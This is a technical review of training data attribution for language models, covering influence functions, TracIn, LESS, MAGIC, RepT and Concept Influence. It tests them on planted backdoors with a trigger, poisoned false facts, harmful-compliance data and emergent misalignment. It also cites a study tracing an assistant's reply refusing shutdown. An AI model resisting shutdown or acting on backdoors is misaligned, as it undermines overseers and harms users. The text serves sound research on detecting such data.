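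Neural networks add worse problems, because many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, leaving no single minimum to follow, and developers usually stop training before they reach one. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore interpreted the formula as predicting the effect of adjusting the finished model to do better or worse on one example, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or its weights. They also replaced H with G + λI. G leaves out the part of the curvature that comes from the network itself, and the damping term λI adds a small number to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse always exists. This gives the formula a clear meaning for a half-trained network, but it no longer describes retraining without the example.

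### What the affordable versions leave out

For Qwen2.5-7B, the Hessian would have (7.61 billion)² entries, or about 58 billion billion. Nobody can store a matrix that large, let alone invert it, so every method for large models simplifies the formula.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which leaves out interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs to a weight matrix are independent of the gradients at its output, so two small tables can replace one large one. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, this reduces the number of entries from 165 trillion to about 39 million.

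In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to study a model with 52 billion weights, though they covered only its feed-forward layers and a fraction of its pretraining data. One test case was a reply in which an assistant refused to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In the largest model, the top text was a scene in which an AI called Hal is lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. This text seems to have influenced the reply through its meaning, but the team validated EK-FAC against the redefined quantity and left open how well that quantity reflects real training.

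TracIn leaves out the Hessian altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, started from a single training step. A step of size η on example z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), which lowers the loss on a test example z′ by about η∇L(z) · ∇L(z′). In the toy model that chose between "yes" and "no", the weight gradient was (−2.19, −2.92), and its dot product with itself is about 13.4. A step of size 0.01 should therefore lower that example's own loss by 0.134, and the true drop is 0.130. TracIn adds up such products over checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

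TracIn score = η₁∇L(z) · ∇L(z′) at checkpoint 1 + η₂∇L(z) · ∇L(z′) at checkpoint 2 + …

The sum skips the steps between checkpoints, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also lists as a possible source of error. It also ignores how each step changes the effect of all later ones. Leaving out the Hessian, which measures curvature, can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, and the test gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (3, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). Their dot products with the test gradient are 3 and 1, so A seems more important. Dividing each component by the curvature along its weight changes these scores to 0.3 and 10, so B ranks higher.

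Garima and colleagues also object that leave-one-out can miss the influence of near copies. TracIn instead divides the fall in loss during training among the training examples, so each copy gets credit. This measure may be more useful for Vetter and colleagues' 5,400 similar medical questions.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapts TracIn to choosing fine-tuning data. It replaces the training gradient with the update that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would make. It computes gradients only for LoRA's weights and randomly projects them down to 8,192 numbers. It also uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product, because short answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise dominate. LESS ignores both the Hessian and the gradient's length, so its scores can't show how much an example mattered. Still, training on the 5% of examples it ranked highest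 often worked better than training on all 270,000.

LoGra keeps a Hessian but makes it much smaller. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, project the output gradient g and the input x separately onto chosen directions before multiplying them, so they never compute the full weight gradient gxᵀ. On Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens of data, this processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC. However, it discards the part of the gradient outside the chosen directions.

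One version of LoGra keeps approximately the directions with the highest curvature. Choe and colleagues argue that this loses little, because damping suppresses the other directions anyway. Under their assumptions, a direction with curvature c keeps c/(c + λ) of its contribution, where λ is the damping. With λ = 0.1, that is 99% for a curvature of 10 and 9% for a curvature of 0.01. But in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that restricting the calculation to high-curvature directions made predictions of retraining clearly worse on two small image datasets. They used a damping of only 0.0001, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest heavy damping is itself a source of error.

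### Three reasons for failure

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions mostly don't work on language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B with LoRA on datasets where they expected certain examples to be responsible for each test answer. For a harmful answer, the expected examples were 20 harmful ones mixed with harmless ones. In other tests, they were examples from the same category as the question or with the same trigger phrase.

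The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind for Llama. LiSSA and DataInf both approximate the inverse Hessian. The last column gives the results when examples are ranked by how similar their hidden states are to those of the test answer.

| Test | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples in 40 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
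| 20 harmful examples in 80 | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 harmful examples in 250 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten kinds of grammar task | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

Picking at random from the 250 examples would succeed 8% of the time, so a score of 0.1% can't be due to noise alone. A few harmless examples with very large gradients may have topped the list for almost every question. Xia and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by using cosines. The team also assumed which examples were the right answers, and never tested this by removing single examples and retraining. Defining the right answer as an example of the same kind favours hidden-state similarity. However, the team also fine-tuned new models on the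 examples each method selected, and the gradient-based selections gave worse models for emotions and grammar.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the approximation of the inverse Hessian is too poor to help. They prove that if H has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions, the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by λ. Influence functions then reduce to gradient dot products. They tested this on simulated random matrices with up to 2,048 rows, not on the Hessian of a language model. As the matrices grew, their damped inverses became more like the identity.

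Low rank alone does not justify this conclusion. In a direction with a curvature of 10 and a damping of 0.1, the correct factor is 1/10.1, or about 0.1, while the simplified version uses 1/0.1 = 10. The simplification is safe only if the curvature is small compared with the damping, or if the gradients lie outside the curved directions. LiSSA gives nearly the same scores as the dot product, but that is also weak evidence that the Hessian is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues explain that LiSSA usually starts from the plain gradient and may need thousands of steps, and that stopping early has the same effect as adding damping.

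The second explanation is that nobody knows when a fine-tuned model has converged. The team tested the methods on checkpoints saved throughout fine-tuning. The gradient methods' accuracy stayed low and unstable, with and without the Hessian, while hidden-state similarity did consistently well. This fits the earlier objection that the formula assumes the model has reached a minimum, which it may never do.

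The third problem is the most fundamental, because better mathematics might not fix it. Influence functions rely on changes in the weights, but Li and colleagues argue that changes in the weights need not track changes in behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama on harmless, harmful and mixed data, then measured how far the weights had moved and how often the model complied with harmful requests. Harmless data changed compliance by 0.24 percentage points and harmful data by 90.71, yet both moved the weights a distance of 0.13. The mixed model behaved almost exactly like the harmful one, but its weights were 0.16 away from those of both the harmful and the harmless models.

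This shows that distance between weights is a poor measure of difference in behaviour. The influence formula instead multiplies the movement of the weights by ∇φ, which keeps only the part that affects the behaviour. If φ depends only on the first of two weights, the movements (0.13, 0) and (0, 0.13) are equally long, but multiplying by ∇φ = (1, 0) gives 0.13 for the first and 0 for the second. The experiment would count against the formula only if this product also failed to track behaviour, which the team did not measure.

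### Format instead of content

Another objection is that gradients may be similar because the answers look similar. Xia and colleagues wrote that LESS goes "beyond surface form cues" to find examples of the right kind of reasoning. Kim, Jung and colleagues tested this in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026) by varying the task and the answer format separately. They rewrote five benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and predicting what code does, in seven formats each. Some formats asked for true or false, others for one of four options, and one for structured data. They then compared the gradients of 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets.

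Gradients from two datasets with the same format but different tasks had an average cosine of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. The cosine was about 0 for two datasets with the same task but different kinds of format. A trivia question and a mathematics question that both ask for "true" or "false" therefore have more similar gradients than two versions of the same mathematics question in different kinds of format. The pattern held in eight models from four families, and at every stage of training the team examined. The team left out the gradients of the token tables at the model's input and output, so shared answer words can't directly explain the pattern.

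The team then examined the data that LESS had selected for three other benchmarks, none of which had examples in the pool. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, answers consisting of a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the pool. For a benchmark that calls for step-by-step reasoning, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common, and for one with short answers, short answers were 1.9 times as common.

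Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on the right format often does raise benchmark scores. LESS may therefore be correctly identifying examples that lower the loss, but it would be a mistake to infer shared reasoning from this. When the answer is a single letter, learning to reply with a letter can account for much of the reduction in loss. A researcher who wants to know why an answer is harmful could let φ be the difference between the loss on that answer and the loss on a harmless answer in the same format, which should cancel much of the format's effect.

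The study also measured plain gradient cosines, without a Hessian. Many examples share a format, so the directions that control format may well have high curvature, and dividing by the Hessian would then reduce their weight. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a good curvature estimate. A method that does include curvature found the thematic matches in the 52-billion-weight model, but those matches were to pretraining documents, which rarely have a fixed answer format.

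### Better curvature and exact influence

If crude approximation is the main problem, better approximations should predict the results of retraining more accurately. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, then compute the rank correlation between the measured results and the method's predictions. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average.

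In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to compute the full Hessian, using 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. Each setting took about 5,000 retraining runs. Better approximations of the Hessian generally gave better scores. The full Hessian scored about the same as or higher than the version without the network's own curvature. The version that also ignores links between layers scored lower, and EK-FAC scored lowest. Those links mattered more in deeper networks, so EK-FAC may work less well on language models with dozens of layers, though Hong and colleagues tested at most eight.

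Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, refines EK-FAC's estimate with a few hundred more steps of calculation. For an image classifier, with averaging over several trained copies, the score rose from 0.25 to 0.6. The weights and the influence formula were the same, so the gain came entirely from evaluating the formula more accurately.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the inverse Hessian by differentiating through the training run itself. Each training step computes new model weights from the old ones and a batch of examples, so the final behaviour is the result of one long calculation in which each example can be made to count slightly more or less. MAGIC starts from the finished model and works backwards through the steps with the chain rule. At each step, it calculates how a small change in how much each example counts would have altered the final behaviour, including through its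 effect on later steps. Adding these effects over all steps gives each example's exact influence, even if the model hasn't converged.

One test of MAGIC used Gemma 2B, fine-tuned with LoRA on general instructions. MAGIC predicted the loss on test questions after retraining without a random 1% of the examples, with an LDS of 0.97. EK-FAC and another gradient method, TRAK, did no better than guessing. The comparison puts both at a disadvantage, because they predict the average over many training runs, whereas MAGIC predicts one run with the starting weights and data order fixed. Predicting a single run is the right approach for investigating a particular model, but it requires a complete record of how that model was trained.

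MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model for each behaviour it traces. That is practical for one worrying answer after a short fine-tuning run, but not for thousands of answers or for pretraining a large model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share this computation between questions by tracing weighted combinations of them. On a language model with 92 million weights and 500 questions, the exact method scored 0.995, while their best shortcut scored 0.55 with a fifth as many backward passes. Training also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which requires adjusting some standard training procedures.

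MAGIC's results are strong evidence that weights can be a suitable unit for attribution. MAGIC traces influence entirely through changes in the weights, yet it predicts behaviour almost perfectly, at least when behaviour means the loss on a test answer. It should not be able to do this if changes in the weights were too loosely connected to behaviour, as the third explanation of Li and colleagues implies. Methods that use less compute therefore probably do poorly on language models more because of missing curvature, outsized gradients and unfinished training than because they rely on the weights.

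Exact influence still describes only small changes to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed more examples, up to 20% of the training set, for the same reason that the prediction for a mean is less accurate when a large group is removed. Someone tracing emergent misalignment may want to know what would happen without any of the harmful examples, which can make up most or all of the dataset. Retraining once without them takes less compute than MAGIC and measures this directly. MAGIC is more useful for ranking the harmful examples, provided that small changes to their weights affect the behaviour at all.

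## Tracing behaviour to training data through representation gradients

Li and colleagues concluded that influence functions mostly fail on language models, and a year later proposed a replacement, Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), that does not use weight gradients. RepT compares each training example with a bad answer, using one hidden state and one representation gradient from each. A representation gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden state. Subtracting it from the hidden state steers the model towards the target text, so two examples with similar representation gradients correspond to similar steering vectors.

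RepT found nearly all the bad examples planted in the training sets, and did far better than six weight-based methods. It is less clear that RepT succeeded because it uses representations instead of weights, or that it measures what caused the behaviour.

### The case against weight gradients

Li and colleagues object that weight gradients are too large, that their signal is spread too thinly, and that a change to a single weight has no readable meaning.

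The size of weight gradients matters much less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Most of the team's experiments used LoRA with a rank of 4 on two attention matrices per layer, which gives Llama 2 7B about 2.1 million trainable weights. Each example's gradient then takes up 8 MB, compared with 25 GB when every weight is trainable. Newer methods also avoid building the full gradient. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compresses it to 64 numbers per weight matrix and runs the backward pass through only the last four layers. It processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) saves compressed gradients during training, which computes gradients anyway. This made LoRA fine-tuning only 2.6% slower on a model with a billion weights. Size is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid weight gradients, at least for fine-tuning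 data.

The claim about a thin signal can hold for a whole answer, but not for a single token. One token's weight gradient is the product gxᵀ of the output gradient g and the input x. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, that product has 12.8 million entries, all determined by the 7,168 numbers in g and x. The dot product of two such gradients is (g · g′)(x · x′), so spreading the signal over many weights loses nothing. A whole answer's weight gradient adds up the contributions of all its tokens, and the rest can obscure a few important ones. A method could avoid this by using fewer tokens while still working with weight gradients.

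The argument about meaning also applies to hidden states, since their individual numbers need not mean anything. RepT only measures how similar its vectors are, without reading a concept from them. Li and colleagues also rely on their earlier finding that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far, but gradient methods also use the direction of the movement.

### How RepT ranks training examples

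RepT first chooses a layer by running the model on a small set of task examples and measuring how similar the hidden states are at each pair of adjacent layers. The similarity usually dips in the middle or drops at the last layer, and RepT uses the layer where it is lowest. For example, if the similarities after four successive layers are 0.95, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.93, it picks the third. If there is no single lowest point, it uses the last layer.

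Li and colleagues call the dip a phase transition and think it marks the states most relevant to the task. A dip shows that a layer changed the hidden state a lot, but the change may be unrelated to the behaviour being traced. In their tests on harmful data, the choice of layer hardly mattered, and only the early layers did slightly worse. For false facts, layers with low similarity did better. The last layer usually worked well in both cases, so a user could probably use it without searching for a dip.

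RepT then runs the model forwards and backwards once on every training example and every bad answer. It saves the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt and the representation gradient g at the first token of the response. Joining them end to end gives what the team calls a signature:

signature = (h, g)

score = cosine(signature of training example, signature of bad answer)

For Qwen2.5-7B, a signature has 7,168 numbers. RepT ranks the training examples by score and treats those at the top as the most responsible.

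h is meant to summarise the prompt just before the answer begins, and g is meant to show how the hidden state would have to change to begin that answer. This description of g is slightly inaccurate if RepT reads g at the position of the first response token. A transformer predicts that token at the last prompt token, so the hidden state at the first response token can affect only the words that follow.

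### Which half decides the ranking

A cosine between joined vectors depends mostly on the longer half. If the hidden states of both examples have length |h| and their gradients have length |g|, the score is

score = (|h|² × cosine of hidden states + |g|² × cosine of gradients) / (|h|² + |g|²)

If the hidden states have length 10 and the gradients have length 0.1, their squared lengths are 100 and 0.01, so the hidden states get 99.99% of the weight in this average. The gradients could then only decide between examples whose hidden-state cosines are nearly equal. The table compares this case with one where the two halves have equal length. The last column gives the product of the two cosines, which is the cosine between weight gradients for a single token when h is the input to the weight matrix and g is the gradient at its output.

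| Training example, compared with the bad answer | Hidden-state cosine | Gradient cosine | RepT, lengths 10 and 0.1 | RepT, equal lengths | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar prompt, same correction | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Same prompt, opposite correction | 1 | −1 | 0.9998 | 0 | −1 |
| Unrelated prompt, same correction | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the bad answer complies with a harmful request, and the training set contains the same request followed by a refusal. Training on the refusal makes the harmful answer less likely, so the refusal example should be at the bottom of the list. The weight gradient ranks it at the bottom, but RepT with unequal lengths ranks it at the top. The product can be derived from the effect of a training step, but Li and colleagues give no such derivation for their sum.

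They describe no rescaling of the two halves, and their results give mixed evidence on whether the hidden state dominates. For harmful data, the joined vector beat either half alone on all three models, which would be surprising if the gradient contributed almost nothing. But the signature's norm stayed stable as responses got longer. The loss averages over all response tokens, so a longer response should have a smaller gradient at its first token. The stable norm therefore suggests that the hidden state accounts for most of it.

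The balance could also vary between examples. Gradients are close to zero when the model is confident, and a fine-tuned model is confident about the answers it has learned best, so the gradient half could count least for the examples with the greatest effect. Scaling each half to length 1 before joining them would avoid this, and it is worth checking whether the released code does so.

### Results on planted examples

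Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on ordinary instructions mixed with bad examples:

- For harmful data, they mixed 250 harmful requests and answers with 4,750 ordinary ones.
- For backdoors, they took 5,000 ordinary examples and changed 250 of them, adding the trigger "TY" to the start of the prompt and an insult to the answer.
- For false facts, they used the set of 1,000 examples in which 100 replaced silver's symbol, Ag, with Na, and a similar set that replaced Canada with Korea.

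The training produced the bad behaviour on over 99% of the harmful and backdoor tests and on 78% to 87% of the false-fact tests. Models trained on clean data almost never showed it, except for Llama 3, which complied with 11% of harmful requests.

The table shows the results for Qwen. Each percentage is the share of planted examples among the top N results, where N is the number of planted examples, so a perfect ranking scores 100%. The number in brackets is the area under the precision–recall curve (auPRC), which is higher when planted examples rank higher.

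| Method | Harmful data | Backdoor | Ag → Na | Canada → Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 10.7% (0.116) | 4.8% (0.054) | 43.4% (0.656) | 38.9% (0.636) |
| LoGra | 12.3% (0.205) | 5.4% (0.047) | 52.7% (0.723) | 45.3% (0.748) |
| LESS | 29.2% (0.728) | 7.7% (0.113) | 22.8% (0.330) | 24.7% (0.415) |
| RepT | 96.6% (0.997) | 99.7% (1.000) | 96.9% (0.992) | 91.7% (0.939) |
| Random ranking | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

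RepT's lowest percentage on any model was 88.2%, for Canada on Llama 3. The weight-based methods performed close to chance on backdoors. They did better when only a few of the responsible examples were needed. On Qwen, 97.8% of LESS's top ten results for harmful data were planted examples, as were 97.5% of the top ten that influence functions returned for silver.

The auPRC values can mislead, because Li and colleagues computed them only over the top of each ranking. LESS has a fairly high auPRC of 0.728 for harmful data, although its top 250 included only about 73 of the 250 planted examples. The percentages are a better guide for someone who wants to remove all the bad data.

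The tests were also easier than real cases, because the prompts alone reveal most of the planted examples. These prompts ask for something harmful, start with "TY", or concern silver or Canada, while the others are general instructions. A method that only compared prompts might therefore do well. Li and colleagues had already found in 2024 that hidden-state similarity almost always ranked an example of the expected kind first, but was less good at finding all of them. With 20 harmful examples in a set of 250, its top 20 contained 51% of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral. RepT seems to be a large improvement, but the datasets differ, and the RepT paper's six baselines don't include hidden-state similarity. The paper compares RepT with it only in the test of each half of the signature.

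The results also don't show that switching from weight gradients to representation gradients caused the improvement. RepT differs from LESS in two other ways: it uses one layer instead of all of them, and one token from each part of the text instead of the whole answer. RepT got worse when it pooled the features of all tokens, so the choice of tokens explains part of its success. A fairer test would give a weight-based method the same tokens and layer.

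LESS's results also fit Kim and colleagues' finding that gradients reflect an answer's format more than its content. LESS did best on harmful data, where answers often open with a phrase such as "Sure, here's", and worst on backdoors, where the planted answers are as varied as the clean ones apart from an added insult.

### Running time and storage

The team also timed the methods on harmful data. Precision here means the share of planted examples among the top 100 results.

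| Model and fine-tuning | LESS, hours | RepT, hours | LESS, precision | RepT, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 0.56 | 0.37 | 85.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, LoRA | 4.76 | 4.97 | 38.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, all weights | 140 | 0.43 | 28.3% | 99.8% |

On the largest model, LESS was slightly faster than RepT and stored 32 KB per example instead of 64 KB, contrary to Li and colleagues' claim that RepT has the fastest processing times and the lowest memory use. Both methods need a forward and a backward pass through the model, and with LoRA, calculating the weight gradients adds little computation. RepT was far more accurate in about the same time. It also kept its accuracy when a random projection reduced each signature to 2,048 numbers, so it could use much less storage.

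With full fine-tuning, RepT was over 300 times faster than LESS, which has to compress a gradient of nearly 7 billion numbers for every example. LoGra and the method of Reddy and colleagues never build that gradient. The RepT team didn't time LoGra because it requires its own training framework, so the test doesn't show how RepT compares with the fastest weight-based methods.

The paper also doesn't explain why the precision of LESS is 85.1% here for Llama 2 7B with LoRA, but 42.5% for the same task and model in the main results. RepT has a large advantage with either figure.

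### From examples to words

RepT can also score the individual tokens of a training example. It scales the representation gradient at each token to length 1, adds up those of the bad answer, and takes the dot product with the gradient at each training token:

token score = (sum of scaled gradients in the bad answer) · (scaled gradient at the training token)

If a two-token answer has the scaled gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1). A training token with the gradient (0.6, 0.8) scores 1.4, and one with (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.2. The score uses only the gradients, not the hidden states themselves. Calculating it requires only one backward pass per example, whereas a weight-based method must calculate a separate gradient for each token.

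Li and colleagues illustrate the score with the wrong answer that the element with atomic number 47 is Na. In a training example about the denarius, a Roman silver coin, the token "Na" scored highest. This is the right word, but a text search for "Na" would have found it too. Li and colleagues give no accuracy figures for token scores over a larger set.

After fine-tuning, the model may assign "Na" such a high probability that its gradient is tiny. Scaling every gradient to the same length stops longer gradients from outweighing it, but also gives unimportant words equal weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests a related correction, replacing the usual loss with −ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct token. This divides the token's gradient by 1 − p, so a token predicted with 99% confidence gets a gradient 100 times as large. The change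 improved every method tested when judged by retraining, in one case by a factor of 4.9.

### From finding examples to explaining behaviour

RepT's ranking is good at finding a group of examples already known to be jointly responsible for a behaviour. To show that it identifies causes, the team would have to retrain the model without the top-ranked examples. The preprint of the paper, which Li and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026, reports no such test in the main text or appendices. Reddy and colleagues ran this test with weight gradients, and Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* ran it with probes on hidden states.

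High precision doesn't guarantee that removal would work. On Qwen, RepT's top 250 results for harmful data missed about 8 of the planted examples. In the 2024 study, 20 harmful examples in a set of 250 raised Llama 2's compliance with harmful requests from 0.24% to over 90%. Eight among several thousand harmless examples may have much less effect, but only retraining would show whether they still have any.

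A harder test would include training examples that look responsible for the behaviour but aren't. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses a backdoor dataset for Qwen3-8B in which some prompts contain the trigger but have harmless answers. Removing all the harmful examples and retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 81% to 5%, while removing the harmless examples with the trigger left it at 81%. If hidden states dominate RepT's signature, RepT could rank both the harmful examples and the harmless ones with the trigger near the top. Li and colleagues' backdoor set had no such harmless examples, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* found that distractors consistently made attribution worse.

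Planted backdoors are a weak test of attribution. In *Traceprop*, gradient attribution found them no better than hidden-state similarity or ranking examples by gradient length, though neither of those methods estimates how an example affects a particular answer. Reddy and colleagues set a harder task, with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They scored each example by how similar its weight gradient was to the gradients of misaligned answers that training on the insecure code had produced. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% of the time for a Mistral model. The prompt would help RepT less on such data, so testing RepT on it would show whether its gradient half is useful.

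Hidden-state and gradient methods also rank the same data differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods, including hidden-state similarity but not RepT, on seven models fine-tuned with LoRA. They found little agreement between the two families, so at least one must be ranking examples by something other than their effect on the model. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, suspect similarity-based methods because they lack the causal basis that retraining provides.

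Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested RepT only on curated fine-tuning sets, and that it may not work for subtle biases that come from many examples together. Emergent misalignment could be such a case. When all 5,400 medical answers are harmful in similar ways, there is no planted minority to find, and a ranking by similarity may reflect how closely each question resembles the test question more than how much each answer changed the model.

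## Scoring training data against a concept direction

RepT ranks training examples by how closely they resemble one bad answer, so the answer's subject, length and format can affect the ranking as well as its fault. Someone who wants to know what made a model sycophantic can instead use the concept as the target, represented by a steering vector v for sycophancy.

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) looked for the examples a network needs to learn a concept direction and found no small critical subset. More recent methods start from a known direction and look for examples that would raise the model's projection onto it.

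### A concept in place of a test answer

Influence functions usually predict how each training example affects the loss on a bad answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced this loss with v · h, the projection of a hidden state on v while the model processes a test text:

concept influence = −∇(v · h)ᵀH⁻¹∇L

L is the loss on the training example, H is the Hessian, and both gradients are with respect to the model's weights. A positive score means that giving the example more weight in training would raise the projection. Ranking examples from highest to lowest score therefore puts those most responsible for the concept first.

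The method still needs test texts to compute h. The team took replies from the fine-tuned model, picked the five that a judge model rated highest for the trait, and averaged their gradients. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC.

One test reply gave advice on violent revenge, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. To see what kinds of training examples each method scored highly for this reply, the team grouped the examples by their active sparse autoencoder features. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence ranked groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly. One reply is weak evidence, but removing whole groups of examples and retraining also changed the model's behaviour more when the groups were ranked by Concept Influence.

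### From a gradient to a subtraction

Concept Influence needs a weight gradient for every training example, so it takes as long as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues derive two much faster scores from it. Each row of the table makes one more assumption than the row above. The symbol g is the representation gradient for the training example at the layer where v applies, h(training) is the hidden state for the training answer, and h(own) is the hidden state for the model's own answer to the same prompt. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged.

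| Score | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| −∇(v · h)ᵀH⁻¹∇L (Concept Influence) | – |
| −vᵀMg | H = I: the loss curves equally in every direction |
| −v · g | M = I: training on any example carries over equally to every test text |
| v · h(training) − v · h(own) (projection difference) | −g is proportional to h(training) − h(own), with the same factor for every example |
| v · h(training) (vector filter) | The model's own answers all have the same projection |

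The minus sign matters because g points towards higher loss. In the toy model that chose between "yes" and "no", g was (−0.73, 0.73) when "yes" was correct. With v = (1, 0), −v · g is 0.73, and subtracting the gradient raises the projection from 3 to 3.73. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign when they define Concept Influence, and later treat g as if it pointed towards the training answer. The two slips cancel, so their projection difference and vector filter have the right signs, but anyone who used the intermediate formulas as printed would reverse the ranking.

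Setting H = I, as TracIn does, can reverse a ranking. The matrix M describes how a change at the training text carries over to the test text through the weights they share. For a single weight matrix, M is the identity matrix times the dot product of the two inputs, so it is zero for a test input that the training step would not affect. With M = I, the score no longer depends on the test text, so it can't show whether a trait spreads from code to ordinary conversation or stays in code.

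Replacing the gradient with a difference between hidden states is harder to justify. In the toy model, −g equals (1 − p) × (1, −1), where p is the probability of "yes", the training answer. If the model samples its own answer, it writes "yes" with probability p, so h(training) − h(own) averages (1 − p) times the difference between the hidden states for "yes" and "no". Both quantities therefore shrink as p rises, but they are proportional only if that difference lies along (1, −1), the direction that produces the choice. Ye and colleagues found that states from just before a behaviour steer much better than states from after it has appeared, which is a reason to doubt that the two directions usually match.

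### When the two fast scores disagree

Let v = (1, 0), so that the projection is the first number of the hidden state, and compare two training examples:

| Example | Projection of training answer | Projection of own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The vector filter ranks A first, and the projection difference ranks B first. The projection difference gives the right ranking for predicting how fine-tuning will change this model, as long as its assumptions hold. The model's own answer to A's prompt already shows almost as much of the trait as the training answer, so training on A can add little. Training on B pushes the model from an answer that projects to −0.3 towards one that projects to 0.5.

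The vector filter gives the right order if the model's own answers all have similar projections. If both were −0.3, A would score higher than B on both measures, with a projection difference of 1.1 to B's 0.8. The filter is also better for finding the texts that contain the most of a trait, whatever the model would have written. The projection difference is noisy if it relies on a single sampled answer. Suppose the model's answers to A's prompt project to 0.7 half the time and to −0.5 otherwise. A single sample would then give A a difference of either 0.1 or 1.3, while its true difference, using the average projection of 0.1, is 0.7, almost as large as B's.

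Harmful text and text that makes a model harmful can differ in practice too. For *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its replies to other questions were misaligned. They used EK-FAC to estimate each example's influence. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the misaligned share to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference. The most influential examples also varied between models, and a ranking computed on one model generally worked less well on another. A classifier whose only input is the text gives an example the same score whichever model is being trained.

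### Retraining on filtered data

Kowal and colleagues tested their rankings on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: biased political opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and wrong solutions to GSM8K math word problems. Half the examples in each dataset were flawed. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples by their contribution to the trait "evil", removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained. A judge model then scored the retrained models' replies for evil from 0 to 100.

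Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model much more evil than training on everything. For the insecure code dataset, training on all the examples produced a score of about 1, and training on the selected examples produced a score about ten times as high.

The two fast scores beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the flawed answers resemble the evil replies the judge is meant to detect. Wrong arithmetic was harder for them. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the flawed solution doubles 48 instead of halving it. Nothing in that solution sounds evil, so its projection on an evil vector may be no higher than a correct solution's. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on this dataset. The evidence on projection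 difference is unclear. Kowal and colleagues describe it as less reliable than the gradient methods on such data, but they also cite GSM8K as a case where it can do well and the filter fails.

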